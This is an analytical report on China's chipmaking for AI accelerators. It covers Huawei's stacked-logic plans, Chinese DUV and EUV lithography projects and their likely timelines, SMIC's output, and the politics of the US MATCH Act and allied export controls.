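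Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint. It also shortens some connections, because a signal can cross to the other layer instead of travelling along the die. Huawei says its 2026 phone chip, which is only partly folded, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. The chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, slightly more than TSMC achieves in a single layer with N3P.

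Huawei aims for 400 million in 2031 and describes this as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. The transistors would still be the 5 nm or 7 nm type, so Epoch AI expects the chip to use more energy and cost more than a real 1.4 nm chip. Stacking also doesn't save wafers, because a two-layer chip needs about twice as much silicon as its footprint suggests, and SMIC still has to print all of it.

The first Ascend accelerator with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Huawei will use phone chips until then to improve the process, for two good reasons. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts of heat and an accelerator hundreds, which are hard to remove from between two layers. Losses also multiply if a factory bonds whole wafers, as with Huawei's custom HBM:

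| Die | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-layer stack |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Largest accelerator die, 800 mm² | 12% | about 1.5% |

Bonding failures would reduce these yields further. Huawei needs a process with fewer defects, spare circuits that can replace faulty ones, or a way to test dies before it joins them.

Nvidia will probably stack logic before Huawei does. Its Feynman accelerator, expected in 2028, will reportedly use stacked logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. With two such layers, it would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as an unfolded Ascend made on SMIC's N+4 process.

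### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 China began mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (Potkin, 2026), though the plan was for only about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The same person said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai founded in 2023, makes the machines. It has absorbed teams from the older state toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

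A later Financial Times report gave a higher target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but named Yuliangsheng as the manufacturer. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) compares the two reports. Since Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share teams and an address, the two targets probably include some of the same machines.

SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's lithography machine, so far on simpler chips than accelerators. SMIC has bought some of the machines but still relies on ASML for production. The Financial Times compared the design to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Tom's Hardware says the Yuliangsheng machine can reportedly make 28 nm chips with one exposure per layer and could reach 7 nm by multipatterning. Nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns one pattern with the next, and multipatterning depends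 on both.

Some of the machine's most important parts are foreign. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from second-hand equipment. Delays at Japanese suppliers have also held back production in 2026. China has a domestic supplier of DUV light sources, RSLaser, but ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the market.

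Huawei has invested in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources, and it persuades factories to try the machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan compared this role to project management. The government helps by requiring at least half the equipment for new chip production capacity to be Chinese. Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. They supplied 35% of all the equipment that the country's chip factories bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging.

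Five machines a year is less than 4% of ASML's 130, but ASML supplies the whole world with machines for every kind of chip, so even a small Chinese output could matter for AI. By the earlier calculation, 20 machines that worked as well as ASML's could process about 43,000 wafers a month, enough to replace much of the equipment behind SMIC's present advanced output. China has not shown that its machines can work that well. The Swiss bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

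### Chinese EUV projects

Chinese advances in EUV are at very different stages, though news reports often describe any of them as a step towards replacing ASML. A light source is one part of a lithography machine. A complete prototype also needs optics that can project a pattern and a stage that moves the wafer precisely. It may then take years to print a working chip with the prototype, and printing one chip is much easier than printing thousands of wafers a day at a reasonable cost.

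The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in October 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives its output as just over 15 watts, from a 1,000-watt laser with a conversion efficiency above 2%. Those figures are consistent, since 2% of 1,000 watts is 20 watts and the machine loses some light. The source can run continuously for 100 hours, and 90% of its parts are Chinese. These are the company's own specifications, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) could not confirm that they describe the model shown at the fair.

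A separate group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by making plasma with an electrical discharge and a laser. The table compares both with ASML:

| EUV source | Output | Share of ASML's current output |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | 15 watts | 2.5% |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 watts | 17% |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 watts | 42% |
| ASML, current | about 600 watts | 100% |

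Using a bigger laser would create other problems for Langdao. At 2% efficiency, it would need a laser of at least 30,000 watts to produce 600 watts of EUV light, and the extra heat and tin debris would make the source harder to keep running. A third Chinese team, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, has reached 3.42% efficiency. Commercial use requires about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware.

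TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* is more dismissive of discharge sources. It describes China's source as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power, and points out that the only EUV machine ever delivered with a discharge source went to a Belgian research centre in 2011. That power is well below the Harbin figure, so the two figures may refer to different versions. Even a 100-watt source does not guarantee a commercial machine. Gigaphoton ran a tin source at 108 watts for 24 hours in 2015, yet ASML remains the only company that sells EUV machines.

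The most advanced Chinese project to build an EUV machine is in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. People familiar with the project said it lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. A research institute in Changchun had fed the light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

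The team has used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. These are good enough for a prototype, but building dozens of machines requires factories that can make every part repeatedly. In that respect, the project is further from production than a working prototype suggests.

In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)). ChinaTechNews's *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that China still depended on DUV and that EUV was essential for advanced chips. Huawei reportedly coordinates the Shenzhen project, which gives his confirmation some weight, but it doesn't show how well the prototype works.

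*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports two other possible reasons for China's public announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may want to persuade the US and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. The Shenzhen project is different because China kept it secret.

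### When the machines might be ready

The forecasts for DUV and EUV differ by many years:

| Stage | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Available from RSLaser, though foreign suppliers lead | Langdao's staff expect mass production in 2029–2031 |
| Prototype machine | SMIC began testing one by September 2025 | Generating light since early 2025 |
| Working chips | Tests on simpler chips in 2026 | 2028 (government target); 2030 (people close to the project) |
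| Volume production | 2028–2031 (UBS) | After 2030 (Epoch AI); unlikely before 2036 (UBS) |

The government target and the UBS forecast are compatible, because the target is for chips from a prototype and the forecast is for a machine that factories can use. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. At the same pace, China would produce commercial chips in 2043. UBS forecasts a similar date because it thinks China's lithography is about where ASML's was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines.

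China should develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, because it knows that EUV works and roughly how, and it has engineers who have built the machines. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timing was in doubt. But China has to learn to make the optics, which ASML could buy from Zeiss. Volume production in the mid-2030s seems more likely than in 2030 or 2043, though a single good prototype around 2030 would not be surprising.

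### Enough chips, or a widening gap

The evidence on SMIC supports two different conclusions about China's position over the next few years. One is that the machines China has already imported are enough to make usable AI chips in large numbers. If SMIC gave 20,000 wafers a month, a third of its 2026 capacity, to Ascend 950 dies, the output would be enough for 7.5 million accelerators a year at the yields worked out above. That is equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s, or four times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

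This conclusion holds even with much worse yields. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only 14% of the dies would work, but the same wafers would still provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year. Losses in packaging would lower both figures, and Huawei would need memory for all these accelerators. Once Chinese companies can supply that memory, the lack of EUV will not prevent China from building very large AI clusters.

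The other conclusion is that China will fall further behind. Epoch AI, like McGuire, expects Nvidia's best chips to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027. Huawei's first accelerator close in performance to Nvidia's 2024 B200 is due in late 2028. Huawei plans to reach that performance mainly by putting more silicon into each package, which makes each chip faster but doesn't increase the computing power SMIC gets from a wafer. Nvidia can also use bigger packages, and TSMC makes denser dies for it.

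More wafers would not close the gap. If SMIC used all 80,000 of the advanced wafers it may process each month in 2027 for dies like the 950's, it would make about 15 million H100-equivalents a year and have no advanced chips left to sell to phone makers. Epoch AI expects nearly 100 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2028. Costs are also moving in the wrong direction for China. SMIC needs more passes for each new process, while the cost of a standard EUV exposure should fall by 30% over five years, according to remarks reported by TrendForce.

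Both conclusions are probably right. China can fall further behind Nvidia and still make millions of accelerators a year, because SMIC can print the dies without EUV.

The first conclusion assumes that the imported machines keep running. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already use outside engineers and unofficial parts to maintain older ASML machines. If ASML could no longer service them, SMIC's output might fall well before 2028, the earliest date UBS gives for high-volume production of Chinese replacements.

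## Whether the governments that hold the chokepoints will act together

ASML's engineers help to keep China's immersion machines running, and ASML answers to Dutch law. If the US government wants that servicing to stop, it has to persuade the Netherlands or override it. Most of the other inputs to an accelerator raise the same problem, because their suppliers are spread over five countries. How many governments have to agree depends on the input:

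| Input | Governments with direct authority over the main suppliers | If one of them refuses to take part |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Nobody else can stop the sale without overriding the Dutch |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | ASML or Nikon can go on selling |
| Deposition and etching machines | US, Japan | Tokyo Electron can take orders that American firms have to decline, or the reverse |
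| HBM | South Korea, US | One memory maker could supply all of Huawei's needs |
| Advanced logic dies | Taiwan, South Korea, US | Samsung or Intel could take some of the orders that TSMC refuses |

The embargo on EUV machines has lasted longest, partly because only one government had to agree to it.

### Equipment controls from 2019 to 2024

A Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, after months of American lobbying, and ASML never delivered the machine.

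In October 2022 the US acted without its allies. BIS restricted sales of American machines to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or comparably advanced memory. It also barred Americans from helping those factories. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch engineers could continue. Tokyo Electron could still sell machines similar to those Applied Materials and Lam Research had to withhold.

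The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines in September. Neither rule named China. In October the US claimed authority over two older ASML models if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government began licensing those models itself, so that ASML would apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

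The December 2024 package put this arrangement into US law by exempting Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries from the new rule on foreign-made machines. South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. In return, the US expected Japan and the Netherlands to run similar, though not identical, controls, and ASML could still sell older immersion machines to China.

### What the MATCH Act would do

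Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would require the allies' controls to have the same practical effect as American ones. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), the House sponsor's version of the bill, has two layers.

One covers machines. Exporters would need a licence to send "key chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and officials would normally refuse one. Equipment counts as a chokepoint if none of these countries makes it in high volume with capabilities close to the market leader's. Several types count automatically, regardless of what China can make. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do.

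The other layer covers particular buyers and reaches almost any item over which the US can claim authority, including ordinary tools and spare parts. The buyers fall into three groups:

1. Factories in China that make advanced chips.
2. Plants of certain companies that American controls already restricted at the start of 2026. The bill identifies these companies only by pointing to a 2022 defence law, which names SMIC, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC.
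3. Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment.

The second group would probably include CXMT, even though it is not on the Entity List. The third would make it harder for Chinese lithography companies to get the foreign lenses and light sources that their machines still depend on.

Anyone servicing equipment for these buyers would also need a licence. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. Officials would have to certify that they judge these applications by the same standard as exports, which means a presumption of refusal, though not an outright ban.

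Both layers exempt existing factories in China that belong to companies from outside the restricted countries. The timetable in the April version runs as follows:

| Days after the bill becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | US officials start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls |
| 90 | Officials finish identifying the equipment and factories to be covered |
| 120 | They report to Congress on the talks |
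| 240 | They certify that every ally has matched the controls, or name those that have not |
| 300 | Latest deadline, if the Commerce Department uses its single 60-day extension |
| 5 years | The law expires |

For any ally on the list, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls itself. It could widen the foreign direct product rule or remove the country's existing exemption. It could also restrict components, which may be the most practical method for lithography. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes light sources for DUV machines, is in San Diego. The US could forbid it to supply light sources for machines going to China without claiming authority over the rest of each machine.

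If an ally later adopted matching controls, the US could lift its own for that country. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules or had started granting licences too freely.

### From committee to the defence bill

The bill originally gave allies 150 days, the figure that Stanciuc and other reporters were still using in November. The House committee version raised it to 240. In June Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a further revision as an addition to the annual defence bill. It kept the 240 days and the threat of unilateral action but made several concessions:

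- US officials would consult allies when choosing which equipment to cover.
- The list of equipment covered automatically no longer included everything that the US or any ally already presumes it will refuse to China, along with the associated parts and software.
- Officials could send Congress their certifications in confidence, which might help an ally that wanted to cooperate quietly.
- The Commerce Department would no longer need the formal agreement of three other departments to extend the deadline.

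These changes make the bill easier for an ally to accept, but they do not address the main foreign objection, which is to the unilateral action at the end.

Attaching the bill to the defence bill matters because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the same month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move to add three export-control measures, apparently the MATCH Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of accelerators; and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report their location.

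According to Stanciuc, support for the MATCH Act grew in November after reports linked Jensen Huang, who had already resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, and the allegations have no obvious connection to lithography.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the final defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, since the Dutch trade minister arranged an urgent trip to Washington a few days later to try to stop it. As of 7 December the act was not yet law.

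If the president signed the package at the end of December, the allies would have until late August 2027 under the 240-day version. Chinese factories could use that time to buy machines, as Huawei's suppliers did with HBM in 2024. At a fifth of ASML's 130 or so immersion machines a year, China would receive about 17 in 240 days. At the 41% share used earlier for 2024, it would receive about 35. By the earlier calculation, one machine can handle the immersion exposures for about 2,160 advanced wafers a month, so the extra machines would be enough for

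$$17 \times 2{,}160 \approx 37{,}000 \quad \text{to} \quad 35 \times 2{,}160 \approx 76{,}000$$

wafers a month, against an estimated 60,000 for SMIC's whole advanced output in 2026. Many of the machines would go to factories making simpler chips, and Dutch licensing would still block the best models. Even so, a ban on sales that takes effect after eight months might do little to limit China's output of accelerators before 2030. The restrictions on servicing would be much harder to avoid by buying early, although factories could stockpile spare parts.

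### The case for forcing alignment

The sponsors argue that controls with gaps fail. If Applied Materials has to turn down a Chinese order and Tokyo Electron accepts it, the factory still gets its machine and the American company loses the sale. Over time, the lost revenue also leaves American toolmakers less to spend on research. Baumgartner's text therefore lists preventing gaps, preventing circumvention and a "level global playing field" among its aims. A separate clause says that nothing in the bill directs officials to restrict American companies more tightly than their allied competitors.

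The fairness argument applies well to deposition and etching, where American and Japanese companies sell similar machines. It hardly applies to lithography, because no American company competes with ASML. For lithography, the sponsors have to rely on the security argument, which is that SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators on ASML's machines.

The sponsors can also point out that persuasion has been slow. The first Japanese and Dutch rules took from October 2022 to September 2023 to bring in, and three years later the rules still differ. During that time Chinese companies bought very large numbers of machines. A deadline with a penalty would probably produce faster results than more talks, at least on paper.

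### The Dutch government and ASML

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and stepped up its opposition in November, when its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection in Beijing, telling reporters that the Netherlands would always make its own decisions on export controls (观察者网, *荷兰外相在华表态：美国对中国这么干，我们会阻止*, 2026).

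Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went too far because it also covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He is right about parts of the bill. The restrictions on YMTC mainly concern flash memory, and those on Chinese toolmakers would affect machines for every kind of chip. But the immersion machines that matter most to ASML can make AI chips, since SMIC uses them to make Huawei's accelerators.

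The Dutch first tried to separate the MATCH Act from the defence bill. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the link had made the act much more likely to be adopted in the near term, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He also sought support elsewhere in Europe. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf are based there, and Zeiss warned that the measures could disrupt global chip supplies.

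The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination and said European controls worked without leakage. Reports that a Chinese lithography machine uses Zeiss lenses cast some doubt on that claim, although the lenses may have come from second-hand equipment that export licensing would not have stopped.

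On 4 December Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise and unnecessary" and promised a letter to Congress, according to Xinhua's *Dutch trade minister plans U.S. visit to oppose MATCH Act* (2026).

ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, of which about a third, or nearly €11 billion, came from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which would be most of a year's sales to China. ASML could make up some of the loss elsewhere, since memory makers and foundries are short of capacity and want more machines. But much of that demand is for EUV machines, and a production line for immersion machines cannot simply switch to making them.

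Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands would try to stop the law from taking effect even if Congress passed it. The EU has a legal tool for this, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions, but it has worked badly. When the US restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended the regulation to cover them, and large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing their American business. ASML would face the same choice with even less freedom to defy the US. It makes its DUV light sources in California and sells machines to Intel, Micron and TSMC's factories in Arizona, so it would probably comply with American law whatever the Dutch government wanted.

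### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's position resembles the Dutch one, but its firms also face direct American competitors. If Japan matched American rules, Tokyo Electron would lose much of its large Chinese business. Under the MATCH Act, refusing would no longer protect the company, because almost any modern machine contains a chip that lets the US claim authority over it.

Japan also has more reason than most to fear retaliation. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010, and in 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned that China would retaliate economically if Japan tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. A shortage of Chinese minerals would quickly hurt Japanese carmakers, so the companies harmed by a new control might be outside the chip industry.

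If the Netherlands alone tightened its export rules, Japan's Nikon could sell more immersion lithography machines to China. The Dutch therefore have a reason to want Japan held to the same standard, even though they object to an American law that would impose one.

South Korea's memory makers have interests on both sides. Samsung lost a large customer when the US restricted HBM, and both Samsung and SK Hynix have big factories in China that need a steady supply of American equipment. In 2023 the US gave those factories open-ended permission to import it. BIS withdrew the permission in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, then replaced it with annual approvals for 2026. The companies can now keep the plants running but have trouble planning investments that take several years to pay off.

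The MATCH Act's exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would spare these plants from the new restrictions, but it would not cover new ones. Tighter controls on CXMT would hold back the Chinese company most likely to take business from Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korea also gives up much less by refusing Chinese customers than it did in 2024, because the big three can sell all the HBM they can make. That could change when the shortage ends, since a memory maker with unsold stock would again have a motive to look for buyers in China.

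Taiwan has been the most willing partner, at least in public. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Taiwan depends on the US for its defence, and TSMC already risks a large American penalty over the dies that reached Huawei, so both the government and the company have strong reasons to cooperate.

### Reversals in US policy

While Washington was asking its allies for stricter and more permanent controls, it changed several of its own:

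| US action | What happened next |
|---|---|
| January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licence requirements for accelerators worldwide | BIS announces in May that it will not enforce the rule, and rescinds it in November 2026 |
| April 2025: the US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | It reverses the decision in July, and in August arranges to take 15% of the revenue |
| September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule | BIS suspends it in November for one year |
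| December 2025: the president agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the government | Congress moves in December 2026 to ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell |

The Affiliates Rule addressed a weakness in the Entity List, which let sellers supply a listed company's subsidiary without a licence if the subsidiary was not itself listed. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, adding their stakes together. If two listed companies held 30% and 25% of a chip factory, the factory was covered.

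The Affiliates Rule also affected a Dutch company almost at once. Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars based in the Netherlands, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, citing serious problems in how its Chinese owner was running it. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant in response, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of parts. The US suspended the rule as part of its trade truce with China, and the Dutch government suspended its own order nine days later. The Dutch denied acting under American pressure. Still, the Netherlands had gone through a damaging dispute with China, partly because of an American rule that lasted only six weeks.

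The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, and the rule was to return the next day unless BIS extended the pause. The truce now runs into January 2027, and China has extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium to match. Reinstating the rule during the truce would put this exchange at risk.

Congress and the administration also disagree with each other. Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export-control law to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026)). According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

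### Trading the leverage away

An ally that gives up sales to support a control needs some confidence that the US will keep the control in place. The US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 accelerators to China weakens that confidence. The Netherlands could reasonably ask why ASML should lose billions in sales to limit China's computing power while Nvidia is allowed to sell there. Nvidia has sold very few H200s in China, but that is only partly reassuring, because Chinese restrictions were a large part of the reason.

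A trade may also benefit one country at the expense of companies in another. China's ban on gallium and germanium applied to exports to the US, so American buyers gained when China suspended it. If the US one day relaxed equipment controls in exchange for minerals, it would gain by giving up controls that had already lost Dutch and Japanese companies their Chinese customers. Each such trade would also show China which materials it could usefully threaten to withhold.

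So far the US has traded away rather little. It kept the main controls on HBM and chipmaking machines throughout the truce, even though Chinese negotiators reportedly asked it to relax those on HBM. A defender of the administration could argue that controls are worth having partly because they can be traded, and that the US gave up little when it traded the Affiliates Rule for relief from China's rare-earth restrictions.

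The MATCH Act would make equipment controls harder to trade away. A president can suspend a BIS rule within days, but changing a law takes another vote in Congress, and the bill allows only one short extension. That should make American promises more believable to the allies. The president would still have some discretion, because officials can approve a licence even under a presumption of refusal.

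### Using it too much

The opposite danger is that the US overrides its allies so often that they try to escape its reach. This happened after 1999, when the US put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules, which applied to any foreign satellite with an American component. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia responded by selling satellites it advertised as free of American parts, including some to China. American companies complained for years about lost business, and the US relaxed the rules in 2014.

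ASML would find this much harder because it would have to replace or move its Californian light-source business. Under the MATCH Act, even one chip made with American tools would also put a machine back under US authority. Removing American technology from the whole supply chain could take decades, so the US can probably compel ASML and Tokyo Electron to obey for the next several years, even if their governments object.

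The United States has less power to compel the Dutch and Japanese governments to help. Their customs officers check what leaves their ports, and their investigators have the authority to question local companies about a suspicious order. BIS has a small staff and could not easily replace them. If the Dutch government regarded the American rules as illegitimate, it could decline to enforce them without breaking Dutch law, and smaller suppliers with no American business might risk selling.

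The US would also need its allies' cooperation for new controls, such as one on the Dutch and Austrian hybrid-bonding machines that future HBM is likely to need. A treaty that tracked every accelerator from the factory would require even more cooperation, including access for inspectors to Taiwanese and South Korean plants and Dutch records of where each lithography machine had gone.
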